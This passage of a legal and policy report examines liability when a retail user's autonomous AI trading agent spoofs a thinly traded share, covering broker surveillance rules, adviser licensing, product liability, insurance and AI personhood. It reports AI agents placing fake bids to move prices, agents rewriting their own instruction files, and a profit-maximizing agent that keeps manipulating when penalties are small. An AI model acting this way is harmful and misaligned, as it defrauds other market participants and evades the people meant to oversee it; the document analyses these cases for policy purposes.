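Surveillance staff must also receive immediate reports of completed trades. The broker must have direct and exclusive control of these safeguards, so it could not rely on Maya telling her agent to spend no more than $500 at a time.

In 2014 the broker Wedbush Securities paid $2.44 million and admitted breaking the rule by letting customers trade through platforms whose risk settings it did not fully control. Thousands of largely anonymous overseas traders were using its access, and some of their trading looked like layering. The SEC did not have to prove that anyone at Wedbush wanted to manipulate a price. For a broker that admits AI agents, Wedbush is a more useful precedent than the fine on Knight Capital under the same rule, because the Knight case followed an accident with the firm's own software.

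### Surveillance after the order

Pre-trade checks stop accidents well but are bad at catching spoofing, because a spoofer's large bid looks much like a genuine one. Brokers therefore also have to review trades afterwards. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA (2025) puts manipulative trading under financial crime prevention, alongside money laundering. FINRA expects firms with market access to review trades for possible manipulation, according to ACA Global's *FINRA Releases 2026 Oversight Report Highlighting AI, Cybersecurity, and Compliance Risks*.

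One of FINRA's own rules fits Maya's case closely. Rule 5210 forbids brokers to engage in or facilitate "disruptive" trading, which includes a frequent pattern with these steps:

1. Someone places several limit orders on one side of the market.
2. Supply or demand changes.
3. That person trades on the other side.
4. They then cancel the original orders.

This definition does not mention intent. If Maya's agent made the same kind of trades every week, FINRA could pursue the broker for facilitating them, even though nobody had planned them. The rule would not cover the first offence, because one $180 episode is not a frequent pattern.

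Regulators have fined brokers for poor surveillance. In 2025, before it offered agentic trading, Robinhood paid FINRA $26 million in fines for a range of failings, including failures to detect, investigate or report suspicious activity such as manipulative trading.

### FINRA's advice on AI agents

FINRA's existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses. One of them, Rule 3110, requires a supervisory system suited to the firm's business. *GenAI*, a new section in FINRA's 2026 annual report, warns that AI agents may exceed their authority, that people may be unable to trace their decisions, and that a badly designed reward could lead an agent to harm investors or markets. It suggests that firms consider where a human should oversee an agent, how to track what it does and how to restrict it.

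This advice concerns agents that brokerage firms use themselves. It appeared in December 2025, months before Robinhood opened its market connection to customers' agents. In January 2026, Ruppert described in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* the kinds of agent that firms were exploring, including some that execute trades and others that watch for manipulation. Brokers may need the second kind because staff could hardly review the activity of 150,000 customers' agents by hand.

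FINRA's 2027 report, published on 7 December 2026, is stricter. It suggests safeguards such as detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems, according to Almazora (2026) in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*.

 

Almazora notes that a quarter of FINRA's member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA is advising professional firms to keep AI agents away from trading systems, while amateurs connect their own to brokerage accounts. The advice isn't binding, and it fits a back-office assistant better than a product whose purpose is to trade. But a broker that supplies its own trading agent would have to explain why it ignored the advice. The law firm Debevoise had already warned in *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025) that brokers and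 advisers face significant regulatory risk when they use such agents without meaningful human oversight.

### Does an amateur's agent count as algorithmic trading in the EU?

MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm decides details of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with little or no human intervention. Software that only passes orders to an exchange does not count. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, reads the definition broadly in a supervisory briefing from February 2026.

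Maya's agent chose the share, price, quantity and timing, so its trading easily fits the definition. It would fit less clearly if she approved each order.

However, the duties that follow fall on investment firms, and Maya is a private client. A firm that trades algorithmically must notify its regulator, test its systems, set trading limits and be able to cancel all its open orders at once. It must also make sure nobody can use those systems for market abuse. If the broker supplies the agent, a regulator could well decide that the broker is trading algorithmically. If Maya connects an outside agent, the broker can reply that it only carries out her orders. The safeguards on the same bid for 12,000 shares could therefore be very different depending on who supplied the agent.

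MiFID II has separate rules for direct electronic access, in which a client sends orders straight to an exchange using a broker's trading code. The broker must check that the client is suitable, monitor the client's trading and block orders that could break the market-abuse rules. The broker and client must have a written agreement, but the broker remains responsible under the directive whatever the agreement says.

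These rules probably do not apply to Maya's case, though they would suit it. Under a 2017 EU regulation, a client has direct access, rather than ordinary online brokerage, only if the client can control the exact fraction of a second at which an order enters the market. An agent that sends a request to a broker's server, which then handles the order, does not have that control.

Article 16 of MAR narrows the gap by requiring anyone who executes trades professionally to detect and report suspicious orders, including cancelled ones. This duty applies regardless of the client's status or the type of software. UK brokers have the same duty.

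### Is somebody giving investment advice?

A broker that only carries out orders owes the customer less than an adviser does. Under the US Investment Advisers Act, an adviser is someone in the business of advising others about securities for pay. Advisers generally must register and owe clients a fiduciary duty, which means putting the client's interests ahead of their own. The lawyers on LexBlog think it is unsettled whether an autonomous agent's trades amount to advice. If they do, the adviser could be the developer, the platform or a firm that licenses the agent to users.

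How specific the user's instruction is should matter a great deal. A user who tells an agent to buy $100 of a named share whenever it falls 2% has already made the investment decision, while Maya, who typed "make money", left every decision to the agent. Robinhood's test agreement describes its agent as carrying out strategies that the user configures and authorises, which fits the first user's case but fits Maya's poorly.

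A developer can reasonably argue that it sells a general-purpose assistant and is not in the advice business. It would have more trouble comparing itself to a newsletter publisher. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that publishers of impersonal investment newsletters did not have to register, but an agent that reads Maya's balance and trades for her is hardly impersonal. Advertising the agent's skill at picking shares would also weaken the developer's position.

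A broker doesn't need an adviser's licence to give advice that is "solely incidental" to its brokerage business and carries no special charge. In 2019 the SEC said that unlimited discretion over a customer's account falls outside this exemption. If a court treated the choices of Robinhood's own agent as Robinhood's, the broker could therefore need an adviser's licence. The group could instead offer the product through the registered adviser it already owns, which manages portfolios under the name Robinhood Strategies. In the EU, an agent that trades without asking the customer looks more like portfolio management than advice, but a firm needs a licence for either.

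Registration would mainly protect Maya, and that protection would be limited. A client can ask a court to cancel a contract with an unregistered adviser and order the adviser to return the fees. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1979 that this remedy does not cover investment losses, so a client with a $20 subscription would recover little. The larger benefit of registration is that a licensed firm would have to maintain compliance procedures for the agent's trades.

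### Thirteen questions for the SEC

In May 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy" (*Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*). He also promised not to dictate which models firms use. His principle works for an agent that a broker builds into its own app. It is much less helpful when Maya connects somebody else's agent, because the broker can say that she deployed it.

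House Democrats led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman wrote to Atkins on 23 June and asked him to answer 13 questions by 31 July. Foster and Sherman (2026) ask whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces any of the broker's obligations, and when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser. They also ask what liability developers bear, whether the SEC has required limits on order size, and whether similar agents could all trade the same way at once.

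The letter contains an appeal for the SEC to revisit a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in software that brokers and advisers use with investors. The appeal seemed unlikely to succeed because the agency had withdrawn the proposal in June 2025.

No public reply to the letter seems to have appeared. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) reports none as of 13 August and notes that the letter was a request from members of the minority party, not a subpoena. The SEC may have replied privately. The lack of a public reply does not suspend the market access rule or a broker's surveillance duties, but it leaves the adviser question open while the number of users grows.

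### The Mills Review

The UK regulator has at least started planning. The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), led by executive director Sheldon Mills and published on 6 July, drew on a survey of more than 5,000 UK consumers and reports that one in five adults are already open to AI making decisions for them. Actual use is much lower at Robinhood, where about half a percent of customers had agent accounts in September.

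The review makes seven recommendations to the FCA's board. Three of them bear directly on agents like Maya's:

- Secure and adapt the regulatory perimeter, the boundary between activities that need a licence and those that do not. This is where the adviser question would have to be settled.
- Monitor the move to autonomous models and adapt the rules to it.
- Put in place the foundations for "agentic finance".

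Another recommendation is for the FCA to use AI agents in its own supervision. These proposals do not themselves change what a broker must do. The FCA's Consumer Duty, which took effect in 2023, already requires UK brokers to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers. A broker that encouraged beginners to turn off trade approval could have trouble showing that it had complied.

### Which of Maya's orders should the broker have caught?

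After buying the first 3,000 shares, Maya had $17,000 left in the account. The bids for 12,000 more would have cost about $12,240, which she could afford, and were priced only 2% above what she had just paid. Ordinary credit and price limits would not have blocked them.

| What the agent did | Check before the order | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Bought 3,000 shares at $1.00 | Nothing to catch | Nothing suspicious alone |
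| Bid for 12,000 at about $1.02 | Only a limit tied to the share's usual volume would catch it | Large for a thinly traded share |
| Sold 3,000 at $1.06 | A rule could flag a sale while a much larger bid is open | Sale after the price rose |
| Cancelled the bids | No reason to refuse a cancellation | Completes the pattern |

The best chance to prevent the harm came at the sale. A broker could program its system to pause any agent's sale while the same account has a much larger unfilled bid for the same share, and ask the user to approve it. Some honest customers would have to approve their sales too, but that is a minor inconvenience. The approval message would need to explain the problem, because otherwise Maya would see a profitable sale and accept it. No rule specifically requires this check, but a broker that mentions spoofing in its own agent's terms has a reason to build it.

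Surveillance should have picked up the sequence after the cancellation. One episode might not trigger an alert, but a second or third should. Even without a tag on each order, the broker can tell that software is involved because the orders come from a dedicated agent account.

If the broker had blocked the bids, they would have misled nobody and Maya would have had almost nothing to answer for. If the broker failed to spot them, the EU and UK prohibitions would still apply to the orders, although a regulator could consider the broker's failure when deciding whether to fine her. In the US, her defence would still be that she lacked intent, and the broker's silence would help her prove that she knew nothing. The broker could be penalised even if she was not.

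A broker that does spot the pattern may not be able to tell Maya everything. US brokers must report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more to the Treasury, and the law forbids them to tell the customer about the report. EU and UK brokers must keep their reports of suspected market abuse secret too. The broker can still ask Maya about the bids, warn her that the orders look like spoofing, or disconnect the agent. If it chooses to say as little as possible, she may learn only that her agent account is closed.

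## When does the company that built the agent answer?

If Maya's broker closes her agent account, she might blame the developer, and so might the trader who lost $60 on her shares. Maya has a contract with the developer, but its terms limit what she can claim. The trader never accepted those terms, but his loss was purely financial, and the law on defective products and careless design mostly doesn't cover such losses.

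### Europe's new product liability law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) lists software in its definition of a product, which settles a question lawyers had argued about for decades. The directive applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. According to its preamble, printed in the European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024), it also covers cloud software and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer.

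Liability is strict, but the claimant must still prove the damage, a defect and a link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect. Few claimants could prove this about a language model unaided, so the directive helps them:

1. A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence.
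2. If the developer fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.
3. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely.

The developer can rebut these presumptions. It also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though years of published tests would make this hard to prove for many agent failures. The developer can't rely on its terms of service against the victim, and a user's carelessness doesn't reduce what another victim can claim from the developer.

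A company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable as a manufacturer, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out. If Robinhood sold its own agent in the EU, it would be liable as a manufacturer even though another company supplies the model.

All this would be excellent news for Maya's and Tom's victims if the directive covered their losses. It compensates only three kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
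- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use professionally

The preamble adds that pure economic loss does not trigger liability by itself. The trader's $60 and the $150 that Tom's buyer overpaid are both pure economic loss. ActuIA draws the same conclusion about money that an agent loses for its user. It also reports that in October 2026 the bank JPMorgan Chase warned that customers who give their login details to an agent will bear the losses themselves.

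An agent would have to cause a different kind of harm. If it deleted the user's family photos while clearing space on a laptop, the user could claim the cost of recovering them. Or suppose a buyer trusts the words "never repaired" and leaves the phone he bought from Tom charging overnight, and its faulty replacement battery burns the buyer's sofa. The buyer could claim for the sofa, but he would have to show that a defect in the agent helped cause the fire.

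OpenAI brought Dots to the European Economic Area on 2 December, a week too early for the new rules to cover it. A later update could bring Dots under them, but probably only if it changed the product substantially.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make fault easier to prove in ordinary negligence claims. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). In October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, but the centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. Henna Virkkunen, who heads the Commission's technology policy, has also said the Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced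 AI?*).

The AI Act lets regulators fine developers but gives victims no right to damages. The withdrawn directive would not have secured compensation for the trader in Germany either, because it would have helped claimants prove fault without changing which losses national law compensates.

### The US economic loss rule

US courts have let people sue over software that burned a patient's heart, stalled a truck in an intersection and silenced a baby monitor's alarm. Musser (2025), in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, notes that all these errors caused physical injury. But when bad code costs people only money, its developer faces almost no liability in tort.

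The main reason is the economic loss rule, the US name for the bar on negligence claims over purely financial loss. The same bar protects Maya from the trader. Musser describes two justifications for it. Between strangers, courts fear that a momentary mistake could create unlimited liability. Between parties to a contract, courts prefer that they negotiate remedies in advance. The first justification blocks the trader's claim against the company and the second blocks Maya's, although she could hardly have negotiated remedies when she accepted the company's terms by clicking a button.

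The rule varies by state. In a case about a data breach at the retailer Target, a federal court examined eleven states' versions and found that six did not bar the claims at that early stage. The rule also allows claims of fraud or broken promises, but few software companies promise much.

Musser would treat developers more like professionals, who can be liable for careless work that costs their clients money. Only people with a contract, or something close to one, could sue, so this approach would help Maya but not the trader.

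Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, starts with an example much like Tom's, in which a user tells an AI model to keep an online business profitable and the model defrauds an innocent person to do it. Under established negligence law, the victim has no claim against the developer, even if the developer was careless in building and releasing the model. The law treats the developer like the owner of an escaped parrot that seems to give share tips. The owner owes nothing to a passer-by who follows the tips and loses money.

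Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognise a new duty for developers to take care not to release agents that do things that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a comparable human did them. Courts could then let a jury consider the case based on the agent's behaviour, without further evidence of what the developer did wrong.

This proposal seems the best fit for Maya's victims. It does not require the software to have real intentions, and it does not make developers pay for every financial loss their products cause. It would also cover Tom's case if he had told the agent about the repair and it lied anyway. But it is still only a proposal, and Ramakrishnan also warns that liability could discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the dangers of their own models.

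### Careless design, missing warnings and sales talk

If a court allowed a claim, the claimant would still need to identify what the developer did wrong. Frankfurt Kurnit expects claimants to argue that an agent lacked guardrails, did not require human approval for high-stakes actions, or was sold without being tested for foreseeable misuse. Courts would probably ask whether a safer design was feasible. A safer design for Maya's agent would pause suspicious sales, a feature her broker could also have built.

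A warning would have helped less. Maya's broker already warns customers that they may lose money, but that warning doesn't cover cheating other people. Even with a clear warning about spoofing, Maya would have to spot it in an order book, and the developer's software can do that better than she can.

Yao would make it part of the developer's duty of care to require the user's confirmation before any high-risk act. Maya turned approval off. Yao would count such a waiver against the user when it is informed and specific, but nobody told Maya that the agent might make fake bids.

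US courts have not settled whether an AI agent is a product or a service. In March 2026, a jury found for a plaintiff who blamed harm on the design of Meta's algorithm. *Built to Blame*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, calls that verdict a watershed. It treats a suit the insurer Nippon Life filed against OpenAI the same month as an example of liability for a service. Neither case concerned an agent that trades or sells.

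Maya may do better by relying on what the developer promised. A boast that an agent brings the power of hedge funds to ordinary people is probably too vague to sue over, but a statement that it "checks every order against market rules" is specific enough to be proved false. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid the SEC a total of $400,000 over misleading claims about their use of AI. Such cases protect customers and investors, so they do little for someone on the other side of Maya's trades who never saw the advertising.

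### Workday and its customers' job applicants

*Mobley v. Workday* offers another basis for suing a software company. Derek Mobley sued Workday for discrimination after being turned down by employers that used its software, through which he says he applied for more than 100 jobs. US discrimination laws cover an employer's agents as well as the employer. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the claim to proceed because employers had allegedly delegated to Workday part of a hiring decision that employers traditionally make. Mobley alleged that the software did more than mechanically apply the employers' criteria.

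In June 2026 the judge again refused to dismiss claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). More than 15,000 people have joined the age-discrimination part of the case. On 10 November Workday asked the judge to break up that group, calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*). The hearing is due on 9 March 2027 (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). No court has yet decided that Workday discriminated against anyone.

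The judge's reasoning would fit Maya's agent quite well, because the agent did much more than apply her criteria. But *Mobley* depends on statutes that mention an employer's agents, and the laws on spoofing or false listings do not generally extend to a seller's or trader's software supplier in the same way.

The argument could also backfire on Maya. If the developer is her legal agent, she is the principal, and principals often have to answer for what their legal agents do. She would help her victims sue the developer, but she would also give them the human or corporate wrongdoer they need in order to sue her.

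### A $240 limit on a $20,000 loss

Developers' terms usually leave the user with little to claim. The December 2024 version of OpenAI's general terms capped the company's liability at the greater of $100 or the amount the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. Anthropic's consumer terms have had a similar cap based on six months of payments. If a faulty agent on a $20 monthly subscription lost all of Maya's $20,000, a 12-month cap would limit her claim to $240.

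The same OpenAI terms required users to check the model's output, "including using human review as appropriate", before using or sharing it. That makes much more sense for an essay written by a chatbot than for an agent whose selling point is that it keeps working while the user is asleep.

US courts usually enforce these clauses. Musser finds that they do so routinely for software, even when the customer had no chance to negotiate. A customer can argue that a clause is unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair, but this rarely works.

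European consumers have better protection. Under a 1993 EU directive, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's disadvantage. The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 has a similar test. A court applying either law could well refuse to enforce a $240 cap on a loss caused by the developer's own carelessness. OpenAI publishes separate terms for Europe.

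Even with the cap struck out, Maya would still have to prove that the developer broke the contract or was negligent. Tom can use these rules only if he is a consumer. He probably was one when he signed up to sell a single phone, but he would lose most of this protection if he took out a new subscription to run his phone business. OpenAI's 2024 terms also required a business user to cover OpenAI's losses from third parties' claims about how that business used the service.

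If a regulator fines Maya, she might try to recover the money from the developer, but English courts are reluctant to let people pass a fine on to someone else. In *Safeway v Twigger* (2010), the Court of Appeal stopped a supermarket company from suing its own directors and staff to recover a competition fine. An innocent person may still be able to recover a fine. In *Osman v Moss* (1970), a driver recovered his fine for driving uninsured from the brokers who had failed to tell him that his insurer had collapsed.

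Maya's position is like the driver's if she did not know about the bids, and closer to Safeway's if she ignored a warning. In the US, the SEC normally requires defendants who settle to promise not to seek reimbursement of a penalty from anyone. Maya could not recover the $180 profit from the developer under any of these rules, because giving up money she should never have had is not a loss.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

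The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that accident law should generally put the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. That party will take a precaution if it costs less than the harm it prevents, and nobody else has to take one. An article in Lawfare applies this reasoning to AI agents by examining when a company about to launch one has a reason to spend more on safety. It concludes that existing negligence and product liability law could work with some adjustments. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) similarly criticises the assumption that AI is too unusual for existing law.

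The argument for holding the developer liable gets stronger when the user can't pay the full damages. Suppose Maya's agent posts a false rumour to move a share price, and other investors lose $500,000. If Maya alone is liable and has only $20,000, the investors bear the remaining $480,000.

Her lack of money also weakens her reason to be careful beforehand. The following figures are invented:

1. The chance of such an episode is 1 in 10,000 per user per year. The expected harm is $500,000 ÷ 10,000, or $50.
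2. Maya can't lose more than $20,000, so her own expected cost is only $2.
3. She could prevent the harm by spending time on checks that she values at $30 a year. This would be worthwhile for society, because $30 is less than $50, but not for her, because it is more than $2.
4. The developer has 100,000 users. It could prevent the harm for all of them with a filter that costs $1 million a year, or $10 per user.

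| Who is liable | Maya's expected cost | Developer's expected cost per user | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya only | $2 | $0 | Neither pays for a precaution |
| Developer only | $0 | $50 | Developer pays $10 for the filter |
| Both, each for the full loss | Up to $2 | At least $48 | Developer pays $10 for the filter |

Maya may be more careful than the table suggests, because losing everything she owns would hurt more than the $20,000 figure reflects. But fear would have to make that $2 feel fifteen times as large before the $30 precaution seemed worthwhile.

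At present, the economic loss rule often puts both of them close to zero when carelessness causes financial harm. The developer may still pay for a filter to protect its reputation or keep regulators away, but victims' losses do not force it to.

Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, uses the same reasoning but limits it for financial products. Logue accepts that the developer may be best placed to prevent negligent advice and failures in carrying out trades, and would apply strict liability to those failures. Logue would not extend it to ordinary market risk, because developers would then be insuring share prices. If Maya's agent buys 300,000 shares when it meant to buy 3,000, the developer should pay, but if it buys 3,000 shares and they fall, Maya should bear the loss. Spoofing is neither an accidental trading error nor a market risk, but a developer can take steps to prevent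 it.

### What developers can say in reply

The developer's best objection is that the user may be the only one who knows what the agent is really for. A user who tells an agent to push up a price before selling has caused the problem, and making the developer pay regardless would subsidise him. Making only the developer liable also carries a risk that the three-row table doesn't show, because a user who faces no liability might tell the agent to be ruthless. A sensible rule would let victims sue the developer and let the developer recover from a user who asked for the misconduct, as far as that user can pay.

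Developers also can't see every use of their agents. In the experiments by Shapira and colleagues, the model's provider influenced an agent through training, while the agent's owner controlled its instructions, tools and permissions. The agents could also rewrite their own instruction files. When Maya connects a general-purpose assistant to her broker, its developer may not know which shares are thinly traded or what other orders she has placed.

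This objection is weaker when one company supplies both the agent and the trading account, and when the failure is a common one that the developer could have tested for before release. California bars developers from blaming an autonomous AI, but they can still argue about what they could foresee. The failed Thakkar prosecution does little to help developers, because prosecutors had to prove a crime rather than carelessness.

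The hardest case is an open-weight model that a user runs inside an open-source framework such as OpenClaw, as Shapira and colleagues did with some of their agents. The European Union directive exempts open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects, but a private user who sets up the agent alone may have no company to hold liable.

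Tom could become the manufacturer himself. The directive counts someone who develops a product for their own use as a manufacturer, and it covers products first used in the course of a commercial activity. If he builds an agent from free parts to run his phone business and it destroys a buyer's personal data, he could be strictly liable. Maya probably wouldn't be, because her trading is private.

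Liability for developers may therefore push some users towards software that no company takes responsibility for. That risk is a reason to require brokers and marketplaces to check the agents they admit, but it is a weak argument for exempting developers who can be found and can pay damages.

### Would insurance fix it?

Insurance could make up for a user's lack of money. If Maya had to carry $500,000 of liability cover, her victims would collect from the insurer, and on the figures above the premium would be about $50 a year plus the insurer's costs. An insurer could charge less for an agent with a good safety filter or for a user who keeps approval on. Developers would have a reason to build the filter, because it would make their product cheaper to insure. The developer could also buy one policy for all its users and include the price in the subscription.

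Maya's existing insurance is unlikely to help. Home insurance often includes some liability cover, but usually for injuries and damaged property, not for other people's trading losses. Business insurers have also become wary, and since January 2026 standard wording in the US has allowed them to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. A few insurers sell special cover for AI errors, mostly to companies.

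Insurers can spread independent accidents across many customers. But if 100,000 users run the same model and an update introduces a harmful behavior, the claims could all arrive in the same week. The $50 premium is based on about ten incidents a year among those users. A hundred in a week would cost $50 million, against annual premiums of $5 million. An insurer could cap its total exposure, but then the last victims to claim might get nothing.

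Insurance also does little to change who bears the punishment. Insurers generally refuse to cover deliberate wrongdoing, and the FCA forbids the firms it regulates from insuring anyone against its fines. A liability policy would pay the trader his $60 only if the law made Maya or the developer liable for it. Governments could instead set up a compensation fund that pays victims without proof that anyone was liable. The EU directive lets member states use such funds, preferably not financed by taxpayers, when the liable company is insolvent or no longer exists, but only for the physical, psychological and data losses it lists.

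## Could the agent itself be made to answer?

A compensation fund could also belong to the agent. If software could own money and be sued, people who lost money because of Maya's agent could claim against its fund before anyone argued about who had been careless. No major legal system allows this, and several US states have ruled it out. Scholars have proposed versions of it since at least 1992, and some are more reasonable than they sound. But for a user like Maya, compulsory insurance would provide most of the same benefits.

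### What a legal person needs

Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights and duties, own property, and sue or be sued. The law can grant some of these capacities without the rest. A baby can own a house but can't make a binding contract to sell it. A company can own and sell a house and pay a fine, but can't vote. The legal scholar Lawrence Solum made this point about AI in 1992, writing that the "particular bundle of rights and duties" varies with the entity (quoted in O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, *Law-Following AI*, 2025).

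*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) explains that legal personhood for companies serves practical purposes, such as putting liability in one place and letting investors commit money for the long term. Companies did not get this status because anybody thought they were conscious. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, partly to reconcile Māori and Western ideas about who should look after it.

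Ships are the most useful comparison. If a ship damages a harbour and its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, the victim can sue the ship itself, and a court can arrest it and sell it to pay the claim. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) suggests using the same approach for AI agents whose owners nobody can find. The agent would need duties it could break, money of its own and the capacity to be sued, but it would not need a mind or the right to vote.

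A ship is valuable, though, and eventually has to enter a port, where a court can seize it. A court that seized Maya's agent would get some settings, a chat history and access to a model that anyone can rent for $20 a month. Proposals for AI personhood therefore depend on somebody giving the agent money.

### From a trustee to "electronic persons"

Solum's first example was a program serving as a trustee, managing money for someone else's benefit. One objection was that a program could not compensate anyone if it managed the money badly. Solum replied that it could carry insurance, an answer that often appears in later proposals.

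In *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued for giving artificial agents legal personality, partly because such agents could adjust their behaviour to the law. They also proposed that the law could treat a program as having an intention if assuming that intention is the best way to predict what the program does. By this test, Maya's agent probably intended to mislead the market, because an intention to raise the price best explains its orders.

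In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". This was a long-term option on a list that also included compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, objected three months later that manufacturers would have less reason to prevent harm if the robot bore the liability. In 2018, more than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea.

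The Commission never proposed electronic personhood, and in 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems have no legal personality. Some scholars still favour a limited form of personhood. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites Baeyaert, who would recognise AI for particular purposes while leaving ultimate liability with humans.

### A company with nobody in it

Shawn Bayern, a US law professor, argued that nobody needs to change the law, because software can already run a company. His method uses a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible type of US company whose owners are called members:

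1. A founder sets up an LLC as its only member.
2. The founder signs an operating agreement that makes the company do whatever a certain program decides.
3. The founder leaves, and the company continues with no members.

Matthew Scherer, another legal scholar, objected that US statutes do not allow the last step. Under a uniform act that many states have adopted, an LLC normally dissolves after 90 days without a member. Bayern also described a version that avoids this problem, in which the founder sets up two LLCs, makes each a member of the other and then leaves both. Each company then has a member, but no human members. Scherer accepted that a program could effectively control an LLC this way. No court seems to have ruled on such an arrangement.

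It would be much simpler for Maya to set up an ordinary LLC, remain its only member, put her $20,000 into it and let the agent trade for it. The company would owe its own debts, and her other savings would usually be safe. But an LLC does not protect its owner from claims over her own carelessness, and a regulator could still pursue her based on what she knew.

### Giving the agent something to lose

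In 2024 Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein made a different case for letting AI systems own property. As Leibo and colleagues summarise it, an AI with no property has nothing to lose, so no court can deter it. If the AI owns property, the threat of losing that property may deter it, as it does people and companies.

Leibo and colleagues find an early model in Roman law. A slave owner could give an enslaved person a separate fund, the *peculium*, to trade with, and was liable only up to the value of that fund. The modern equivalent would be to require an AI agent to have registered capital or insurance before it can operate.

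*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) offers the most detailed plan, the "A-corp", a company that humans own but AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its human owner would give a managing AI a secure digital certificate, and the managing AI could issue limited passes to other AI systems, for example to spend up to $100. The other side's computers would check the pass before accepting a deal. This would have helped Sebastian Heyneman, because his agent's pass would presumably not have covered a 24,000-franc sponsorship.

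Anything done with a valid pass would count as the A-corp's own act, so the company could not avoid liability by blaming a rogue program. Its owners could normally lose only what they had invested, although existing exceptions would still apply, including liability for their own wrongs. Arbel and colleagues chose limited liability partly to encourage people to use A-corps, and they are willing to expose owners to more liability if experience shows it is needed.

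Their theory is that losing money or computing power would deter an AI system, even one that feels nothing, because it needs both for almost any goal. AI managers would therefore supervise the programs under them, and badly run A-corps would eventually go broke.

A threat might influence Maya's agent, since one sentence warning of an audit stopped the inflated trades in the CoffeeBench simulation. But that warning worked even though the agents legally owned nothing. And although bad A-corps eventually go broke, that does little to help people who trade with one before then.

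The size of the A-corp's fund also limits how well penalties deter the agent. Suppose the agent earns $180 from each spoof and expects regulators to catch one spoof in 20. A penalty has to exceed $180 ÷ 0.05, or $3,600, to make spoofing unprofitable on average. If the A-corp holds only $1,000, the expected penalty is at most $50 per spoof, and an agent that only maximizes profit will keep spoofing.

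### When the fund is too small

Suppose Maya's agent is a legal person and owns the $20,000 in its account. Bad trades reduce this to $8,000. The agent then posts a false rumour about a company, and other investors lose $50,000. Assume the courts accept all their claims, and Maya has another $15,000 in savings that creditors could reach.

| Who is liable | From the agent's account | From Maya's savings | From an insurer | Victims' remaining loss |
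|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent only | $8,000 | $0 | $0 | $42,000 |
| Agent first, then Maya | $8,000 | $15,000 | $0 | $27,000 |
| Agent first, then a $100,000 insurance policy | $8,000 | $0 | $42,000 | $0 |
| Maya only, with no AI personhood | $8,000 | $15,000 | $0 | $27,000 |

If only the agent is liable, an investor who lost $1,000 gets $160. If Maya is liable too, the investor gets more, but only as much as in the last row, where the agent is not a person and the account belongs to her. Insurance fully compensates the victims, and a legislature could require Maya or the developer to buy it without making the agent a person.

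Trading losses and damages also come out of the same fund, so it is likely to be low just when an agent has been taking extreme risks. Maya could reduce it further by withdrawing the profits every week. Courts can reverse some transfers that cheat creditors, but small withdrawals made months before anyone complained would be hard to challenge. A locked deposit would solve both problems, but few people would lock up $50,000 to let an agent trade with $20,000.

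Making the agent a legal person could help the trader who lost $60 on Maya's shares. His negligence claim fails because his loss is purely financial. If the agent were a person and its plan to mislead counted as intent, he could sue it for deceit, which covers financial losses, and $20,000 would be more than enough to pay him. However, Gervais and Nay's approach could give him a similar claim against a human or company, again without making the agent a person.

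### A shield for the people behind it

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued against electronic personhood in an influential 2017 paper. They warned that people would use artificial persons to avoid liability for their own conduct. They also warned that victims might win rights against an AI system that they could not enforce, because the system has only the money somebody gives it and punishment means nothing to it.

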